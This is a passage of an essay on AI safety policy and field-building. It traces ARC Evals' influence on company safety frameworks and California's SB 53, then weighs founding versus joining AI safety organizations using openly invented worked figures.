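Shared wording is good evidence of influence if it is unusual. Within weeks of ARC Evals' consultations, "responsible scaling" appeared in a press release for a California bill and, slightly altered, in the UK paper. Anthropic introduced its policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols", and SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". This second match is less convincing because European data protection law has required "technical and organizational measures"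 since 1995, and lawyers might have chosen similar words anyway.

Some invented numbers show how much a phrase's rarity matters. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a document drew on ARC Evals' work. If an unusual phrase had a 60% chance of appearing in a document that did and a 5% chance in one that didn't, finding it would raise that probability to 92%. If a stock phrase had the same 60% chance with influence but a 40% chance without it, finding it would raise the probability only to 60%.

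A law's requirements can be more informative than its wording. SB 53 has some counterpart to four of ARC Evals' five parts. Developers must describe their thresholds, their safeguards, how they review risks before deployment, and how they govern the process internally. The law does not require them to be prepared to pause, which is the fifth part.

Named advisers provide more direct evidence. In September 2023, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, a statement of intent for a later bill. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, reports that ARC "was consulted in the development of the bill". SB 294 would have required companies to disclose what they tested for, how they would respond to "warning signs of danger", and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. Wiener later wrote SB 53, so ARC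 Evals' idea could have reached California's law through his office as well as through the companies.

But consulting an adviser does not prove that the adviser changed anything, because politicians often choose advisers who already agree with them. It also matters which document someone advised on. Christiano was one of the experts who reviewed a discussion paper that the UK government (2023) prepared for the Bletchley summit. That paper was about the risks of advanced AI, not the processes companies should adopt, so his review is only weak evidence that he influenced the UK's account of responsible capability scaling.

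The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names three inspirations for the bill: Wiener's earlier bill SB 1047, the EU AI Act, and a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. It mentions neither ARC nor METR as a source, and neither appears on its long list of supporters. In the bill's findings, the legislature instead notes that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". The documented route therefore runs from ARC Evals to Anthropic, then to other companies, and from the companies to the legislature.

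Other provisions came from elsewhere, so a founder who proposed one part of a law should not take credit for the whole. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in US bills to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Wiener told reporters that SB 1047 drew heavily on that order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*.

Jurisdictions that a group did not reach can provide a comparison, but there are few in this case. ARC Evals was in contact with people in California and the UK, and the EU wrote its Code after the companies had published their frameworks. The original EU proposal of 2021 is a better test. It required risk management for high-risk uses of AI, but it sorted systems by use rather than by whether a model had passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023,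 focus on the content services produce and on registration with the authorities. Both examples suggest that governments would have regulated AI without ARC Evals but might not have used capability thresholds.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments among those that had not published a framework. Twelve of the other 17 signatories had published one. The difference may have little to do with ARC Evals, because Chinese companies answer to a different government and face different public expectations.

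### Whether regulation was coming anyway

Sceptics argue, with good evidence, that governments would have regulated advanced AI whatever ARC Evals did. CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, the EU was rushing to adapt its AI Act to generative AI, and governments were meeting at Bletchley. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and ARC Evals, which had only a handful of staff, can't take credit for that.

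When politicians decide to regulate, the rules they adopt can depend on which proposals are already drafted. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, written in October 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were a concrete proposal. Legislators could study the companies' existing policies and hire people who had run them.

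California's experience supports this reply. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but insisted that "safety protocols must be adopted". A year later he signed SB 53, which codifies "voluntary commitments", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Scott Wiener's office. CSIS finds that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

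If legislators mostly write existing practice into law, a group can influence the law by changing the practice first. Without ARC Evals, California might have required companies to publish the kinds of tests and security measures they had promised the White House, with no thresholds set in advance. Or companies might have developed thresholds a little later, borrowing from other industries.

We can turn these possibilities into a rough estimate. Suppose that without ARC Evals there was a 50% chance that California would have had much the same law at the same time, a 30% chance that it would have come two years later, and a 20% chance that nothing similar would have passed before a deadline at the end of 2028. Because SB 53 took effect three years before that deadline, the expected time brought forward is

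0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 years

The probabilities are invented, and other people could reasonably double or halve the result. Even so, the formula shows that a sceptic has to put the first probability close to 100%, which means arguing that the same kind of rule would have arrived at the same time, not just that some regulation was coming.

A ready draft can also displace a better one. In October 2023, ARC Evals revised its proposal after readers worried that people would take it as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. If legislators would otherwise have passed a licensing law that worked well, the proposal did harm. The stricter state bills failed, so it is less likely that such a law would have passed in the United States, although companies could also use their frameworks to argue that nothing stricter was necessary.

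### Publication without a standard

Getting safety frameworks into law is only a step toward reducing risk. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company must describe its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes. It must then follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered by this rule.

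Enforcement may also be difficult. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 shortly before passing it, and New York dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the authorities will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies comply. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework can't make up for a weak framework.

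The voluntary frameworks vary in strength too. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Some have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards under its policy because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic might have added some of these safeguards anyway, since a biological attack carried out with its model's help would have been disastrous for its business.

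Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, the strongest part of its original policy. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) covers a public statement that criticized this decision, among other things.

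SB 53 had taken effect the month before, but it does not require a company to promise a pause. A company that makes a major change to its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even make companies more reluctant to promise much, because California can now fine them for breaking their own commitments. Anthropic had argued in its letter supporting the bill that without such a law, competition could push companies to weaken their safety programmes, but that pressure evidently remained after publication became mandatory.

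ARC Evals had foreseen this problem in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a company to continue despite the danger if its competitors would not stop. The company had to say openly that continuing was no longer safe and press governments to restrain everyone. ARC Evals also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to agree that their laws are not enough. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, reports that in September 2026 the legislators asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace AI development until safety research catches up. The pact would revive the part of ARC Evals' proposal that SB 53 left out, with outside checks and a commitment from all the leading companies at once.

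## Founding an organization or joining one

ARC Evals had only a handful of staff when it proposed safety frameworks, so its record seems to be evidence for founding small organizations. But the team began as a project inside ARC, and its members could have worked for an AI company instead. Anyone with an idea for a research direction can similarly found an organization, take a job at an existing one, or try to start the direction from inside it.

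### The case for founding

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, argued that AI safety needed more organizations because the existing ones were turning away too many capable people. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 capable applicants for every place. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He based this guess informally on Apollo's hiring round, people he had seen rejected by training programmes and larger organizations, and conversations with others who were hiring.

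If Hobbhahn was right, the field loses little when someone founds a new organization. Many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have helped AI companies build more capable models. If the organization fails, its staff can apply elsewhere with more experience. Hobbhahn therefore thought new organizations were worth funding even if more than half failed. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for a year of research.

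Founders may be even scarcer than places for staff. 80,000 Hours' *Founding new organisations* reports that too few people can carry out promising ideas, and that donors would give more if more projects met their standards. But 80,000 Hours expects most projects to fail, and warns that the most obvious ideas are often taken. A founder usually needs an advantage over other people who want to do good, such as enough expertise to see a gap that others have missed. An idea that would occur to anyone looking for something to found has a high rediscovery rate (λ).

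In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) makes a different argument, that founders multiply other people's work. Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He reported that applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year, while the number of AI safety researchers was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would grow sixfold in eight years. Kidd wanted it to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in that time, which would require growth of 33–78% a year, and he thought only new organizations and training programmes could achieve that. He also complained that researchers get more status, better pay and better access to advisers than founders do, which draws potential founders into research jobs.

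Both men have an interest in this conclusion and say so. Kidd also admits that his post contains many "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like. One commenter replied that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because it is hard to get other people to work on the right problem. Some of the people a programme trains would have entered the field anyway.

### The size of the field and the survival of organizations

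Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, about 600 of whom did technical work. At that rate, about 40% a year, the field grows tenfold in roughly seven years. Hobbhahn had wanted it to grow tenfold every two years. Extending the trend gives about 1,400 people by May 2026, but this is probably too low, because McAleese's count misses many academics and staff at AI companies.

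New organizations seem to have created many of the additional jobs. McAleese's list of 70 technical organizations and groups includes 30 that began in 2023 or later, and these employ about 240 of the 620 people at organizations still active. Nearly half of the 240 work for three of them: the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The other 27 average about five people. Even if a new organization survives, its founder will probably lead a small team.

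Survival is harder to measure. The list shows only three of the 70 as closed, and one of those, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ended its technical research but continued as an advocacy group. But McAleese found the organizations by searching the web in 2025, which makes it easy to miss a project that folded after six months. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, describes many websites that people set up enthusiastically and then abandoned. Calculating a survival rate would require a list of new organizations made when they started, and nobody seems to have published one.

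An organization can also close or change without failing. In 2023, Ought, an alignment research nonprofit, transferred most of its staff to Elicit, a company whose product helps researchers. According to a commenter on the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, Ought had spent about $10 million in total and recovered about $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit. Whether that was a good outcome depends on how much one valued the original research.

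### More money and a search for founders

Funding has grown faster than staff. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million in grants in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2023, one of its programme officers told Hobbhahn that people starting an organization would not necessarily find it easy to raise money, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving was itself looking for founders.

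lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains how Coefficient Giving does this. Its staff identify a gap in the field, headhunt someone to fill it, and help that person start quickly. They see dozens of such gaps, including more specialized auditors and better tools for monitoring the reasoning of AI models. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertises for recruiters to help with the search, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on problems "that no one owns". Others are recruiting founders too. keesbrinkmans (2026), in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, describes a two-week course for people who want to found AI safety organizations, which filled 30 places within days and turned some applicants away.

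A funder who has already described a gap and is paying recruiters to fill it will probably find someone else if the first candidate declines. A founder who accepts then only saves the extra time the search would have taken, which might be six months. But lukeprog reports that many critical gaps have attracted no good applications, and a founder's counterfactual impact could be larger there. A candidate can ask the funder how long the gap has been open and whether there is a second choice.

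A founder with an idea of their own is harder to replace. Buhl, who had done some work for an incubator, commented on lukeprog's post that founding one thing yourself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple. Conveying a vision is hard, and so is finding someone talented who isn't already doing something as good.

New money also makes experienced staff scarcer. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder encourages existing grantees to raise salaries and spend more on computing, so existing groups can grow as well. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). An experienced researcher who turns down a new organization today probably has other safety jobs to choose from, which was less true in 2023.

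Much of the money depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent quoted Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Such a crash could badly hurt a new organization with a one-year grant, but it would probably also mean slower AI progress, and so a later deadline.

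### The case for joining

Hobbhahn himself wrote that it is usually smarter to join an existing organization, get mentorship and help it grow from within. He thought nearly everyone already working at a safety organization should stay there.

A commenter added that most people who can found an organization can also be managers at an existing one, where they might do more good. Large companies tend to grow by about the same percentage as small ones, so they add many more jobs. An organization with 100 staff that grows by 20% a year adds 20 people, more than most new organizations employ. A manager who raised that growth to 26% would add as many jobs in a year as a founder who hired six people.

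Hobbhahn replied that existing safety organizations were hiring too slowly for a manager to build a team as fast as a founder could. He added that a manager's skills are of little use if nobody at the organization works on the research direction. Another commenter pointed out that many people live in countries without an AI safety organization and cannot or do not want to move.

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and the results partly support Hobbhahn. Some of the larger organizations could have absorbed more people if not for internal headcount limits. For technical organizations, however, a major obstacle was a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Founding an organization does not create senior researchers, and it can make the shortage worse by taking one from a team of juniors. Hobbhahn's answer was that all mentors start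 as beginners and that new organizations give people a chance to learn. That is a good answer if there are ten years left, but someone who needs two years to become a good mentor has little time to use the skill before a three-year deadline.

Some existing jobs may also have no suitable runner-up. According to lukeprog, Coefficient Giving often hires nobody when a strong candidate turns it down. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

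The post is a recruitment notice, and some readers doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that AI safety already had about 50 grantmakers for some 1,400 people, or 28 people each, which he considered manageable. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the number of people already in the field is the wrong comparison, because finding and starting new grantees takes far more time than renewing grants.

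A middle course is to join an organization in its first year. Studies of startups suggest that early staff have a lasting influence, though less than founders do.

### Judgment, adverse selection and harm

Oliver Habryka replied to Kidd that many more people should found organizations, but not for Kidd's reasons. He wrote that if the aim is to have more people in AI safety, a founder could help Anthropic or Google DeepMind absorb them, though he thinks this would often have bad consequences. Kidd disagreed that a great founder would do more to grow the field at such a company than by starting a research organization or training programme.

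Habryka's main concern was founders' judgment. An ordinary startup that makes something useless will lose its customers, but a safety organization can work on the wrong problem for years as long as its funders approve, so its leaders need their own understanding of what matters. Habryka wanted founders to demonstrate this understanding by publishing their thinking, or at least to spend a long time learning from someone who had. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, but did not think this required research papers or forum posts. He made an exception for founders of research organizations, who he thought should often be leading papers, so his view is close to Habryka's when the organization is founded to pursue a new research direction.

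Habryka and Kidd disagreed more about adverse selection. Once a field offers money and status, it attracts people who mainly want those things. Habryka warned that rejected applicants may turn against the field or try to weaken its standards, and that they learn to look like good candidates. Kidd thought that funders and training programmes could keep their standards high. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings and coding test scores had risen.

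Habryka answered that a falling acceptance rate is what his theory predicts. An invented example shows why. Suppose a funder accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones:

| Share of proposals that are bad | Share the funder accepts | Share of accepted projects that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 3% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |

The funder looks much more selective in the second row, yet its grants are much worse. To keep bad projects down to 3% of its grants, it would have to accept fewer than 1% of bad proposals instead of 10%.

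The mentors' ratings are better evidence for Kidd's view, but Habryka suspected that they had risen because more mentors now wanted people with machine-learning skills. He believed that half of the participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Kidd disagreed, but accepted that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what a good researcher needs to know, and acceptance rates cannot resolve that part.

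Founders can also do harm. Kidd's examples of successful founders were those of organizations such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Habryka thought the central examples were the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, followed by those of Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI models. He expected that if the field encouraged young people to found organizations, the typical result would be another company selling such environments to AI companies.

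Kidd knew of only two startups of this kind that had come out of AI safety, against about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Counting organizations may also be misleading, because their effects differ so much. If each of the two startups did 75 times as much harm as the average safety organization does good, together they would cancel out the good done by all 150.

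Another commenter concluded that founders in AI safety should take fewer risks than ordinary founders. Investors can lose only what they put in, so one great success can make up for many failures. A safety organization can do far more damage than the cost of its grant. Kidd answered that a startup would struggle to make things much worse, because so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for a toxic advocacy group. His answer is reasonable for a small nonprofit studying a neglected problem, but less so for a company whose customers build frontier models.

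### A worked comparison

These arguments concern different quantities, and an example with invented figures can show how they fit together. The unit is what an average hire in AI safety produces in a year, and the deadline is three years away.

Suppose a founder has a 0.4 chance of success. Success would bring forward by 1.5 years a direction worth 20 a year. The expected benefit is

0.4 × 1.5 × 20 = 12

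The organization needs six staff for three years, which makes 18 years of work. Let q be the probability that each of them would otherwise have done safety work of average value. The staff then cost 18q. If the founder took a job instead, they would produce 0.5 a year more than the person who would otherwise have been hired, or 1.5 over three years. Founding is better if

12 − 18q > 1.5

which means that q must be below 0.58. If the founder brings the direction forward by only half a year, the benefit falls to 4 and q must be below 0.14.

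The answer changes a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of founding | Founding is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 − 18q | 0.58 |
| Brought forward by half a year | 4 − 18q | 0.14 |
| Brought forward by 2.9 years | 23.2 − 18q | Any value |
| Nobody outside the organization takes up the direction, so it is worth only 7 a year | 4.2 − 18q | 0.15 |
| A 5% chance of doing harm worth 60 | 9 − 18q | 0.42 |
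| One of the six would otherwise have supervised three juniors, who now find no safety job | 12 − 27q | 0.39 |
| A failing organization closes after one year | 12.6 − 10.8q | Any value |

With this deadline and no adoption lag, an obscure idea (λ = 0.03) would gain 2.9 years and an obvious one (λ = 0.5) about 1.6. For an obscure idea, founding is the better choice even if every employee would have done safety work anyway. A gain of half a year is more realistic for an obvious idea that an AI company would soon pursue and could put to use faster.

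Valuing a direction at 20 a year assumes a lot, because the founder and six average staff would produce only 7 between them. The other 13 would have to come from people elsewhere who build on their work. A founder who expects to run a good team, but doesn't expect others to take up its work, should use the lower figure and will usually do better to join an existing organization.

The last row assumes that the founder recognizes failure after a year and closes the organization. The staff then spend their other two years elsewhere, and the founder takes a job. Closing early matters more than most of the arguments about talent, because in this example the organization fails 60% of the time, and a failed organization that carries on occupies six people for two more years. Even with only half a year brought forward, closing early raises the limit on q from 0.14 to 0.29. Hobbhahn is therefore right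 that staff can move on after a failure, provided somebody closes the organization.

The example undervalues founding in one respect, because it counts only the founder's gain over a replacement in a job but counts the full value of the staff's work in their previous jobs. If their former employers could replace them with people half as productive, the value lost by hiring them would be 9q instead of 18q, and founding would be better at any q if it brought the research forward by 1.5 years. If it brought the research forward by only half a year, q would have to be below 0.28.

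### Where the staff would come from

Hobbhahn's guess of 2 to 20 capable applicants per place suggests that q is low, but q depends on whom the founder hires. Most of the people other organizations turn away are beginners. MATS Research found that organizations short of supervisors want people who can work independently from the start, and a new organization with one busy founder wants them even more. These people are also the most likely to have another safety job.

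Resolution, a new alignment organization, is an extreme case. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it in 2026, its largest AI safety grant so far. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, leads the organization. The other founding staff come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who established the research agenda that Timaeus pursued. They were all already working on alignment, so their q is close to 1. Resolution's counterfactual impact therefore depends on how much more these people can do together and with more money, and on where it recruits the rest of the 40–80 staff it wants within two years.

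The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) may be closer to the other extreme. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded it to look for precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with provable guarantees. The institute takes little away from other AI safety work if its founders would otherwise have stayed in their old fields, but q is higher if they had already decided to work on AI safety and were choosing where.

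A founder can estimate q person by person. Suppose two of the six would leave safety jobs (q = 1 each), two are rejected applicants who would probably find a safety job halfway through the three years (0.5 each), and two would otherwise stay in unrelated academic work (0.1 each). The average is 3.2/6 = 0.53, just below the limit of 0.58. If a third person from a safety job replaced one of the rejected applicants, the average would rise to 0.62 and the founder should join an existing organization instead.

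A popular direction can also draw researchers across the field away from more useful work. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who take risks on ambitious directions and complained that jobs and grants discourage them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that interpretability research had probably been bad for AI safety because of what its researchers could have done instead. Shlegeris is not a neutral judge, since his own organization works on AI control, which competes for some of the same people. But the other work does go undone, and a founder who makes a direction popular is partly responsible for that.

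### Starting the direction from within

Someone can also take a job and start the research direction there. METR's work began inside ARC, and the Circuits project began inside OpenAI. The employer already provides salaries, computers and administration, so the founder can find out whether the idea works before anyone builds an organization around it.

To continue the invented example, suppose that these advantages raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. The host provides only three staff, and the smaller team makes the direction worth 15 a year instead of 20. Starting it from within is then worth

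0.5 × 1.5 × 15 − 9q = 11.25 − 9q

This is better than founding whenever q is above 0.08, and better than taking a job for any value of q. The main reason is that the founder needs fewer people to find out whether the idea is good. A successful team can still leave later, as METR's did.

A founder can start some research directions only by joining a leading AI company. MATS Research notes that people outside these companies cannot study how to build safety measures into production systems, where a change that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at coding.

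In other cases, the potential host is unsuitable. A group that judges AI companies' safety needs to be independent of them, since readers would have good reason to doubt a favorable report from an employee. Even OpenAI accepts, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that some work should be done elsewhere. It gave $7.5 million to a fund for outside alignment research because it believes no single organization can ensure that advanced AI is safe. Independence matters less for research on a new training method, because other people can test the method themselves.

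Funding can also force researchers to leave their host organization. The host may limit headcount, or a funder may want to support the new direction but not the host's other work. Leaving doesn't always require founding a new organization, because under fiscal sponsorship an established charity receives the money and handles the administration while a small group runs its own research. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people try working together for half a year before committing to anything permanent.

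The most serious obstacle is a conflict with the host's interests. A company may welcome research on making its models more reliable but lose enthusiasm when the same team finds a reason to delay a release. It can stop the project or keep only the part that helps sell the product. If the company would have paid for similar research anyway, the new project may replace other safety work in its budget. Nonprofits can have such conflicts too, for example when a new direction casts doubt on the director's own research. Before starting, the founder should ask whether the host would publish an unwelcome result, and whether the team could keep its code and data if it left.

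### What to check before founding

A prospective founder can learn a good deal about the most important quantities in a few weeks:

1. **Who else is close.** Training programmes list projects before there are any results. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), collected projects from four of them, including MATS, and sorted them by theme. Funders also see proposals long before the public does. The search should extend beyond AI safety organizations, because one tracker of safety papers could link only 150 of 954 papers from 2026 to a dedicated safety organization or funder.
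2. **Whether a company would soon do it.** Job advertisements and recent papers give some indication, but it is better to ask the people on the relevant team what they plan to do in the next year. If the direction would help to sell a product, the founder should assume that some company will get there, and use a figure closer to half a year than to 1.5.
3. **Who would join, and from where.** The founder can ask each candidate what they will do if the organization never starts, and ask senior candidates who would supervise their current team. A general expression of interest is worth little, so it helps to name a salary and a starting date.
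4. **Who would use the result.** This means a particular person at a company or regulator who agrees to try an early version. If nobody will, the direction may not come into use before the deadline.

A small test can answer several of these questions at once. 80,000 Hours advises founders to test a very simple version of the idea, designed around one of their main uncertainties, and to keep their current job while they do it if possible. For a research direction, the test might be one experiment and a short write-up for its intended user. The founder should decide in advance which result would lead them to stop, and on what date, since it is much easier to close a project before people depend on it for their salaries.
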